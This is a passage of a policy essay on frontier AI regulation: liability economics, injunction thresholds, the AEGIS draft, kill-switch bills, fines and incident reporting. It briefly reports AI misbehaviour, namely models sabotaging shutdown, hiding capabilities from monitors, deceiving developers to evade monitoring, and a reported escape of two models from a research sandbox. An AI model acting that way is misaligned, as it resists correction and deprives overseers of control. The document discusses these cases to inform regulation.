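The true gap is probably wider. Much of an AI company's value comes from profits it is expected to make in the future, and a catastrophe would wipe out many of those, so the victims might collect far less than $10 billion. They would also have to prove that the model contributed to the disaster. If there is only an even chance that they can, the developer's expected payment halves to $50 million. However, executives may take the precaution anyway because they fear for their reputations or don't want to cause deaths. A developer worth $200 billion could also pay for this disaster in full, so the problem is worst for smaller companies and for the largest harms.

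A fine imposed before any harm narrows the gap between a developer's expected liability and the price of a precaution, but may not close it. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, excluding labour, the June bill's maximum fine for a first violation was $100 million. Adding the $100 million of expected liability gives $200 million, which is still less than the price of the precaution. An order to take the precaution does not depend on what the developer can afford to lose, which is the best argument for allowing injunctions.

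Shavell thought liability works better when companies know more about their risks than officials do, which was Anthropic's point, and that regulation works better when companies cannot pay for the harm or may never be sued. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. He generally recommended combining liability and regulation, in proportions that depend on how serious each problem is. Anthropic partly moved towards this in its August letter, where it warned that if publication were the only requirement, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices", and suggested regulating insurance as one possible remedy. An insurer liable for the whole $100 billion would charge at least $1 billion to carry the risk, and much less if the developer had spent the $300 million, but an insurer with $100 billion would be hard to find.

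### A state that blocks the wrong model

The knowledge problem matters because an official with the power to stop a model can make two mistakes. Call the cost of blocking a harmless model D, and the loss from releasing a dangerous one L. If the model is dangerous with probability p, blocking it saves p × L on average and wastes (1 − p) × D. Blocking therefore pays only if:

p > D / (D + L)

Suppose that keeping a harmless model off the market for a year costs its developer and users $5 billion, and that a dangerous one would do $100 billion of harm. A year-long ban is then worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. The model with a 1 per cent risk justified a $300 million precaution, but it falls well short of this threshold. On average, banning it for a year would prevent $1 billion of harm and waste nearly $5 billion.

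A shorter suspension can be justified at a lower risk. The ordinary limit for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act is 45 days. If the cost of delay builds up evenly over the year, a suspension of that length wastes about $0.6 billion, and the threshold drops to 0.6 per cent. At a 1 per cent risk, a 45-day order is therefore worth issuing, provided the developer can find and fix the fault in that time, but a 90-day order, with a threshold of about 1.2 per cent, is not. The calculation also supports Anthropic's position on deletion, because destroying the weights raises D by the whole cost of making the model again and adds little safety unless somebody is likely to steal the guarded copies.

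The formula gives less support to laws that allow a model to be blocked only when the risk is "imminent". Few judges would call a 5 per cent chance of disaster imminent, yet in this example blocking is already justified at 5 per cent. Requiring imminence protects developers from mistaken orders, but it also lets through some models that ought to be stopped. That may be a sensible trade if officials are often wrong or act in bad faith.

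This formula gives as little guidance as the negligence formula when losses are very large. If L is $10 trillion, the threshold for a year-long ban is a risk of about one in two thousand, and the decision then depends heavily on whose estimate of the risk the law accepts.

### The AEGIS draft: a judge decides

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order.

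The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators the draft also requires, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. American courts normally give some weight to an agency's technical findings and ask whether they were reasonable. Under the draft, the judge would instead decide afresh a question about model capabilities that experts dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce would make the finding and issue the order.

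Hashim argued that the draft made it very hard to block a dangerous model, perhaps harder than under existing law. Calvin, who had defended SB 1047's amendments in 2024 and by then worked for the advocacy group Encode, pointed to the draft's instructions for the judge. They required the court to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public (D in the formula), but not the harm of leaving the model alone (L). This criticism is a little too harsh, because the Commerce Department must already have shown an imminent risk of mass casualties or great damage before the judge reaches that step. But the threshold for damage is only $1 billion, and a judge weighing an order against a possible loss of $100 billion should have to consider the other $99 billion. Adding one sentence to the draft would require this.

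Calvin's comparison with existing law was about the states. According to Hashim, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. State officials were already seeking such orders. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter, thezvi, that eight states suing OpenAI had asked for an injunction against further testing of advanced models until there were adequate safeguards.

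Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), had a more mixed view. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. He also criticised its arrangements for evaluators. Hashim objected that the Commerce Department could never set a standard for what counts as a safe model.

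Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse". He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent dangers in workplaces, and he agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He promised to revise the clause on state law so that states could still regulate a company's ability to shut its models down. He also noted that the draft let a court halt a model's internal use as well as its release. Mowshowitz, who quoted the reply, welcomed the point about internal use but rejected the comparison with workplaces. He argued that a mistake with a frontier model might be irreversible, whereas an unsafe factory endangers the people near it, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue about it afterwards.

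American safety law uses both approaches. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger must ask a court to restrain it, though the court can issue an order lasting up to five days before hearing from the employer. A federal mine inspector can order people out of a dangerous mine immediately. The case for letting a regulator act before going to court is strongest when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because an order that comes a day late is useless. A day's delay usually matters less when the model is on the company's own servers.

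### Distrust of the government that enforces

Anthropic had worried about officials' motives well before 2026. In July 2024 it warned that the Frontier Model Division might harm developers "depending on its opinions or political agenda". In August it urged California not to use SB 1047 for unrelated purposes. This was speculation at the time, since the division did not exist.

By October 2026 Anthropic could cite its own experience of government restrictions. Early in the year the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", and the Trump administration moved to bar federal agencies and contractors from doing business with it. The company had refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Raul (2026) in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*. Raul had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic,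 so he is not a neutral witness, but his account shows why a developer might fear giving the same administration the power to block its models. On 12 June, export-control restrictions forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

These episodes make the fear reasonable. They are weaker support for the draft's remedy, because in both cases the government used procurement and export powers it already had, not an AI safety law. The draft bars every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model, which might have prevented the June shutdown. But Cimino said the bill would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If he was right, officials could still do what they did in June, and they would have to go to a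 judge first only when using the process designed for catastrophic risk.

Mowshowitz drew the opposite lesson from June. He argued that the government can already take a model down without warning, so a formal power with a quick appeal would be better than an improvised one. That is persuasive if the formal power replaces the improvised ones, but much less so if it is added to them. A law that let officials suspend a model for a few days, required a judge's approval to go further, and barred other ways of taking a model down would give both him and Cimino much of what they wanted.

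### Kill-switch bills

Other federal proposals put the decision in different hands.

| Proposal | What must happen before someone can stop a model | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's AEGIS draft | Proof of an imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
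| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| AI Emergency Button Act | No government order; the developer must build in a switch | The developer |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Nothing; release depends on taking part in federal testing | Department of Energy runs the tests |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes furthest. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit them for testing before release, and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Testing would delay every such model, including the harmless ones, so the bill makes sense only if the tests are quick or dangerous models are fairly common.

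The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower than its name suggests. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), which announced the bill on 23 July 2026, described a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the text of the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the power begins only once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident "has occurred". An incident qualifies, even if nobody was hurt, when a model sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides a capability from its monitors, or pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. But if a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, the bill allows no emergency order until that kind of misuse has killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.

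Any order must be proportionate to the incident and could be as mild as suspending one account. The company would carry out the order itself. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. This is close to what Mowshowitz wanted and very different from Anthropic's draft.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Next Web linked the bill to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in the same week, in which two of its models escaped a research sandbox during an internal cyber test. The draft is dated 13 July, more than a week before that disclosure, so the sponsors did not write it in response. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover such an escape. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled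 environment, which an escaped model has left, but it does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the whole episode was a test. Excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment would fix this.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. This removes the fear of an arbitrary shutdown order, but it also leaves no way to stop a company that does not want to stop. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill on 16 September and that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

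The House bill's thresholds, $100 million of computing power and $500 million in yearly revenue from the technology, address most of that worry. But the bill also covers a company that operates "a system that incorporates" a large model, so a medical software firm could qualify if it earned enough from a prescription tool built on someone else's model. Congress could exclude such firms by limiting the duty to whoever trained the model. Homeland Security would also have to update the definitions within 90 days and every year thereafter. Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, saying another study could delay action further.

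## Fines and liability

Few breaches of a safety law would justify an order to stop a model, so most would lead to a fine at worst. Lawmakers have set the maximum fine at very different levels.

| Measure | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for later violations | Maximum for a first violation lasting 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047, June 2024 version | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 30% of that cost | $100 million |
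| California SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act 2.0 (proposal) | $1 million a day | $3 million a day | $30 million |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced | $1 million a day | $1 million a day | $30 million |

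The last column assumes a model that cost $1 billion to develop, excluding labour. It counts a 30-day breach as one violation unless the law or bill sets daily fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* gives California's current maximum and both sets of New York figures. The daily amounts for RAISE Act 2.0, a tougher successor proposed by New York lawmakers, come from PYMNTS, which notes that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days.

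The FRONTIER Act's daily fine comes from the June discussion draft, which was aimed at developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill that the U.S. House received in July covers more companies, because any frontier developer that breaks one of the bill's transparency or reporting duties can face the fine, whatever its revenue. A large developer that operates a frontier model without registering owes a fixed $10,000 a day.

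### The chance of getting caught

A company deciding whether to break a rule has to consider how likely the state is to find out. The economist Gary Becker made this the basis of his analysis of punishment in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If q is the chance that the state discovers and proves a violation, and F is the fine, the company can expect to pay:

q × F

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if doing so saves more than the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. To deter the company, the fine has to be larger than the saving divided by that probability.

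Suppose a developer has promised in its safety plan to run a $5 million testing programme, and the state would catch one in four developers that skipped it. The fine must exceed $20 million for skipping the tests to cost more, on average, than running them. The expected fine is $250,000 under New York's current maximum for a first violation, $2.5 million under the $10 million maximum in the version the legislature passed, and $25 million under SB 1047's June maximum for the $1 billion model in the table. A fine of $1 million a day would reach $20 million after 20 days, but only if a court decided that skipping a test due before release was a continuing violation.

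The current fines are also small relative to the revenue of the companies that pay them. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million roughly every 26 minutes. The EU avoids this problem by tying its maximum fine to revenue.

How much this matters depends on the violation. Anybody can see when a company has not published a safety plan, so q is close to 1, and a $1 million fine is probably more than the company would save by not writing one. A false statement about an internal test is much harder to discover. Raising q from 10 to 20 per cent deters such a statement as much as doubling the fine, and New York and Illinois have taken steps that could raise q. New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law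 Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's law, which requires audits, takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

### High fines and low fines

People who want high fines worry that companies will treat a small one as a fee. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten Israeli day-care centres by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, provides some evidence that this happens. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness there roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have felt less guilty once they could pay. The result may not carry over to AI companies, because a lawsuit by an attorney general is much more public than a charge on a day-care bill and may worry customers and investors. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a small fine is always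 better than none.

Part of the case for low fines is that fines can discourage developers from reporting incidents. Suppose a developer breaks its safety plan and an incident follows. If the developer reports the incident, there is an 80 per cent chance that the state will find the breach and fine it $1 million, so reporting costs $0.8 million on average. If it says nothing, there is a 30 per cent chance that the incident will come out anyway and the state will fine it $2 million, half for the breach and half for the silence. Silence then costs $0.6 million on average, so the developer loses less by keeping quiet.

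Raising both fines to $10 million makes this worse, because silence now saves $2 million instead of $0.2 million. But the result changes if the fine for silence is higher than the fine for the breach. If the breach carries a $1 million fine and silence a $3 million fine, keeping quiet costs $1.2 million on average, so the company should report. The honesty argument is therefore mostly an argument against high fines for what a company reports, and it allows high fines for what a company hides. American aviation regulators use a similar approach. A pilot who promptly reports an inadvertent violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it, unless there was an accident.

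The FRONTIER Act only partly protects honest mistakes. A good-faith statement does not count as false if it was reasonable in the circumstances, but this rule applies to the reports published with new models and not to incident reports. The bill also sets the same maximum penalty for hiding an incident as for most other violations.

Another argument for low fines is that some of the duties are unclear. Richard Craswell and John Calfee, in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), showed that when people cannot tell exactly what the law requires, a large penalty can push them to take more care than is worthwhile, because each extra precaution also lowers the chance that a court will find against them. If they are unlikely to be caught, they may take too little care instead. This is a good reason for caution about fines for inadequate safety plans, but it hardly justifies low fines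 for missing a 72-hour deadline, which is clear enough once the company knows an incident has occurred.

Developers write the plans themselves, so a high fine for breaking a plan also gives them a reason to promise less. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days of enactment. New York's law relies more on developers' own promises, so a very high fine there could lead them to write plans that are easy to follow and do little good.

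### Who would sue, and what they would have to prove

If a model helped cause a disaster, injured people, the families of the dead and businesses with damaged property could sue for compensation, and their insurers could sue to recover what they had paid out. They might sue whoever used the model, the company that built a product on it, and the developer. The user may be dead, in prison or unable to pay, so the developer is often the only defendant worth suing.

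According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have made defendants jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. A court could also have disregarded a corporate structure that a developer had set up unreasonably to limit its liability, which partly addresses the worry that a company can lose no more than it owns. The bill left all existing legal remedies in place.

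Joint liability helps victims but can make a developer pay for other parties' share of the harm. If a court found a developer 10 per cent responsible for an attack that caused $1 billion in damage, and a bankrupt criminal 90 per cent responsible, the developer could owe the full $1 billion instead of $100 million.

To win an ordinary negligence case, a claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. American courts usually don't compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so if a cyberattack shut down a payment network for a week without damaging anything, the shops that lost sales might have no claim.

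Causation is often harder to prove. The claimant has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Let r₀ be the chance that an attack succeeds without the model's help, and r₁ the chance that it succeeds with it. If an attacker used the model and succeeded, the chance that the model made the difference is roughly:

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

If the model raised an attack's chance of success from 5 to 15 per cent, the probability that a successful attack depended on the model's help is 10/15, or 67 per cent. The claimant then wins on this point, because civil courts require only a probability above 50 per cent. If the model raised the chance from 10 to 15 per cent, the figure is 33 per cent and the claimant loses, even though the model made success 50 per cent more likely. In general, the claimant needs the model to have more than doubled the chance of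 success. Courts apply a similar test when people sue over toxic chemicals, where they can use studies of thousands of exposed workers, but nobody has comparable figures for AI-assisted attacks.

Safety laws use looser wording than the ordinary test for negligence. New York's original definition covered harm that a developer had "caused or materially enabled", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final act refers to a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to harm, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But this wording applies to duties the state enforces, and a family suing for negligence would still have to meet the ordinary test.

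### Criminals and modified models

Even if the harm would not have happened without the model, a developer can argue that the criminal, not the company, was its legal cause. Courts sometimes accept this argument. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by victims of the Oklahoma City bombing against makers of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, because the companies could not have foreseen the bombers' crime. But in 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against Boeing and several airlines over the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought Boeing should have foreseen what could happen if intruders reached a cockpit.

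A frontier developer's legal position would probably be closer to Boeing's than to the fertiliser makers'. Its published safety plan describes how it tests whether its models would help someone make a weapon, so the developer could hardly argue in court that nobody could have foreseen such a use. Under American law, someone else's crime generally does not excuse a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against it. Developers therefore also have a reason to resist disclosure duties, because a frank risk assessment is good evidence against them in court.

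Modified models raise the different problem of whether a developer is liable after somebody else removes the safeguards. In 1980 New York's highest court held that the maker of a plastic-moulding machine was not liable for a design defect after the machine's owner had cut a hole in its safety gate. In 1998 it held that the maker of a meat grinder could still be liable for failing to warn users about the danger of removing the guard. A court could treat an open-weight model in the same way, and excuse its developer for safeguards that somebody else had removed but not for failing to warn of the danger. However, a warning is of little use against someone who removes the safeguards on purpose. A court might also ask whether the developer should have released a model whose safeguards were so easy to remove, a question neither case settled.

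### Negligence or strict liability

A developer that took reasonable care pays nothing under negligence law, however large the disaster, whereas strict liability makes it pay for the harm its activity causes even if it was careful. American law already applies strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.

Shavell's main point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) was that a negligence rule makes people careful but does not make them consider whether to carry on with a risky activity at all. Suppose that, after every reasonable precaution, a model still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. Under negligence, the developer ignores this sum and releases the model if it expects any profit, whereas under strict liability it releases the model only if it expects to earn more than $10 million.

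Suppose the developer expects to gain $6 million from releasing the model. If users would gain $1 million beyond what they pay for it, the total benefit is $7 million, and strict liability rightly stops the release. But if they would gain $20 million, the total is $26 million, and strict liability stops a release that would have been worth making. The second case fits open-weight models reasonably well, because their developers give them away.

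Gabriel Weil, a law professor, made the best-known case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wanted courts to treat training and releasing advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He also wanted them to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that the developer had risked a catastrophe too large for it to pay for.

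Suppose a reckless release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, but no company could pay for the disaster if it happened. To make the developer bear the expected cost, a court would have to add $10 billion ($100 million divided by 1 per cent) to the damages for the minor accident.

This would be hard to do under current law. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so punitive damages for an accident that did $50 million of damage would normally be less than $500 million. A court would also need an estimate of how likely the disaster had been, and experts disagree about this as much as they do in a negligence case.

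Bryan Choi, another law professor, defended negligence in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), arguing that it directs attention to the people who build and manage a system. Negligence also has the practical advantage that a legislature doesn't need to pass anything for it to apply. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded that developers already face considerable liability under existing law, though they found a lot of uncertainty about how courts would apply it.

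Little has settled that uncertainty. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide, and treated its app as a product for some of her claims. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the question. The case was also far simpler than one over a catastrophe would be, because it involved one user and no criminal.

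### Insurance and withheld products

Developers reply that nobody will insure them against losses of this size. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one source thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the federal bill's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. A month later, the newspaper reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

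Insurers have no record of past losses, and they also fear that many claims will arrive at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss in a year, expects to pay $100 million that year. If the losses are independent, claims will very rarely exceed about $200 million. But if all the customers use the same model and a single flaw would affect them all, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion. Its expected payout is still $100 million, but it needs about fifty times as much money in reserve.

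Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s, and Congress dealt with it by requiring insurance and capping liability. Each American nuclear site now carries $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Cristian Trout recommended a similar arrangement for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), with strict but limited liability for frontier developers and compulsory insurance. But there are very few frontier developers to share the cost, compared with more than 90 reactors. Six developers would have to contribute more than $2.5 billion each to raise the same amount.

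The difficulty of insuring a loss is a better argument for capping developers' liability, or for having the government pay for losses beyond some limit, than for exempting developers from liability. Without liability, the loss falls on the victims, who are even less able to insure against it.

The fear that companies will withdraw useful products has more support from history. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven most American manufacturers out of that market. In 1986 Congress gave vaccine makers broad protection from lawsuits and set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children. Most proposals to shield AI developers include no such fund.

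Liability can also make users careless, so more of it does not always mean more safety. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely after a 1994 law ended manufacturers' liability for older small aircraft, apparently because owners took more care and flew a little less. But pilots can reduce their own risk, for instance by not flying at night, in a way that the victims of an engineered disease could not. The economic argument for liability, which goes back to Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), is that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That will often be the developer of a closed model, but less often the developer of an open-weight model once it has been released.

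### Attempts to limit liability

The FRONTIER Act gives licensed verifiers broad immunity. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, not for property damage, and only if they could show wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than usual. Without some protection, a small assessment firm might refuse work that could expose it to a billion-dollar claim. But the immunity also removes much of the firm's financial reason to be careful. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models the verifier has approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it.

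In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors their AI makes while a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional is using it. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour, explain its known failures, and keep this information up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate wrongdoing. The idea is sensible, since a doctor who knows a tool's limits can check its advice. But the bill has little to do with catastrophic harm, such as a terrorist using a model to make a weapon, because it only covers AI used by professionals serving clients.

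Illinois's SB 3444, from state senator Bill Cunningham, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had testified for the bill and Anthropic had opposed it. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks and help avoid a patchwork of state rules.

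The bill would have shielded developers only where the harm was greatest. A developer that was careless, but not reckless, would have remained liable for an accident that killed 99 people and injured nobody else, but not for one that killed 100. A cap on liability would have provided the limit on losses that OpenAI could reasonably say a company needs, while still making the developer pay the first billion dollars. Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315.

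Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, took the opposite approach in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could pass stronger laws. The bill would settle the question the Florida case left open. But claimants would still have to show that a defect caused the harm, so the bill would help people injured by a chatbot more than people attacked by a criminal who had used a model.

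Like the FRONTIER Act, both federal bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Some businesses would welcome new bills. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules in a roadmap it published in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues.

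## Disclosure, incident reports and outside audits

California and New York both dropped a general duty to prevent catastrophes, but they now require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Disclosure met less resistance partly because the biggest companies were already doing it. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that major developers had made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, and criticized only their inconsistent reporting. A developer that publishes a system card, the document describing a new model and its tests, can comply with the rules on model reports by including the required information in it.

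Disclosure also avoids the question that made SB 1047 so contentious, because nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to decide whether a company has published a document. The obvious weakness, as Anthropic pointed out in 2024, is that a company can set itself a very low standard. The drafters of SB 53 seem to have accepted this. They wrote that safety would also "depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but they did not make due care a duty.

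### Safety plans and model reports

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, security, how the company uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year. Under the act, it can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

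Hochul's amendments copied these requirements into the RAISE Act, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. New York also makes large developers file a statement of who owns them and help pay the running costs of the new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can add reporting requirements by regulation, a power that no Californian agency has under SB 53. A developer that accepts the act's current requirements can therefore still object that it does not know what the office will add later.

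Outsiders can check a company against its published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards it had promised in its framework. OpenAI denied it. The two sides disagreed about whether the promise covered every model with strong hacking skills or only those that could also work alone for long periods. Companies word these frameworks themselves, and a court may one day have to decide what they require.

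Under SB 53, only large developers have to cover their catastrophic-risk assessments in reports on new models and say how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts. They must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they risk little if they don't comply, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

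### Incident reports

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours of when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

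California's incident report is short enough that it largely answers the natural complaint that tight deadlines will have engineers writing to a regulator, and getting the facts wrong, when they should be containing the incident. The report requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The developer can send corrections later. A company could produce that in 72 hours, which is how long New York's financial regulator already gives banks and insurers to report cyberattacks. A better complaint is that developers may have to file much the same report in several places. California and New York have partly addressed this, since each can designate a federal reporting rule that developers may follow instead, though New York also requires a copy of the federal report.

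The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. In both states, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 also excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. The escape of two OpenAI models from a research sandbox in July 2026 would therefore probably not have counted unless the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that met those conditions. Definitions this narrow are unlikely to produce many trivial reports, and the bigger danger is that officials won't hear of a serious failure until someone has been injured.

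### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

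California law already protects employees who report law-breaking. The additional protection for safety staff who report serious dangers matters because a developer can create such a danger without breaking any law, especially if its main duty is to follow a plan it wrote itself. But an engineer outside the safety team who notices the same danger has only the ordinary protection.

New York's original act had a section on retaliation that also covered contractors and company officers, but Hochul's amendments removed it. By contrast, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among the distinctive features of Illinois's law. Companies can reasonably worry that a disgruntled employee will leak trade secrets. SB 53 limits that risk by protecting disclosures to officials and colleagues, not to journalists, and by exempting the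 reports from public-records requests. With these protections, officials may hear about a skipped safety test that nobody outside the company could have discovered.

### Trade secrets and help for attackers

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has taken the trade-secret objection to court, in a challenge to AB 2013 rather than SB 53. AB 2013 is a Californian law that makes developers publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argued that the law takes its property in breach of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

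In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, were already working to comply, according to the advocacy group CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

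*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the required summary to an ingredient label. Rashkovich's organisation filed a brief against xAI, so he is not neutral. The comparison fairly describes the law, which requires general descriptions of the data, not the data itself. It is weaker as an answer to xAI, because a food company's rivals already know about ingredients like flour, but an AI company's rivals might not know about an unusual source of training data.

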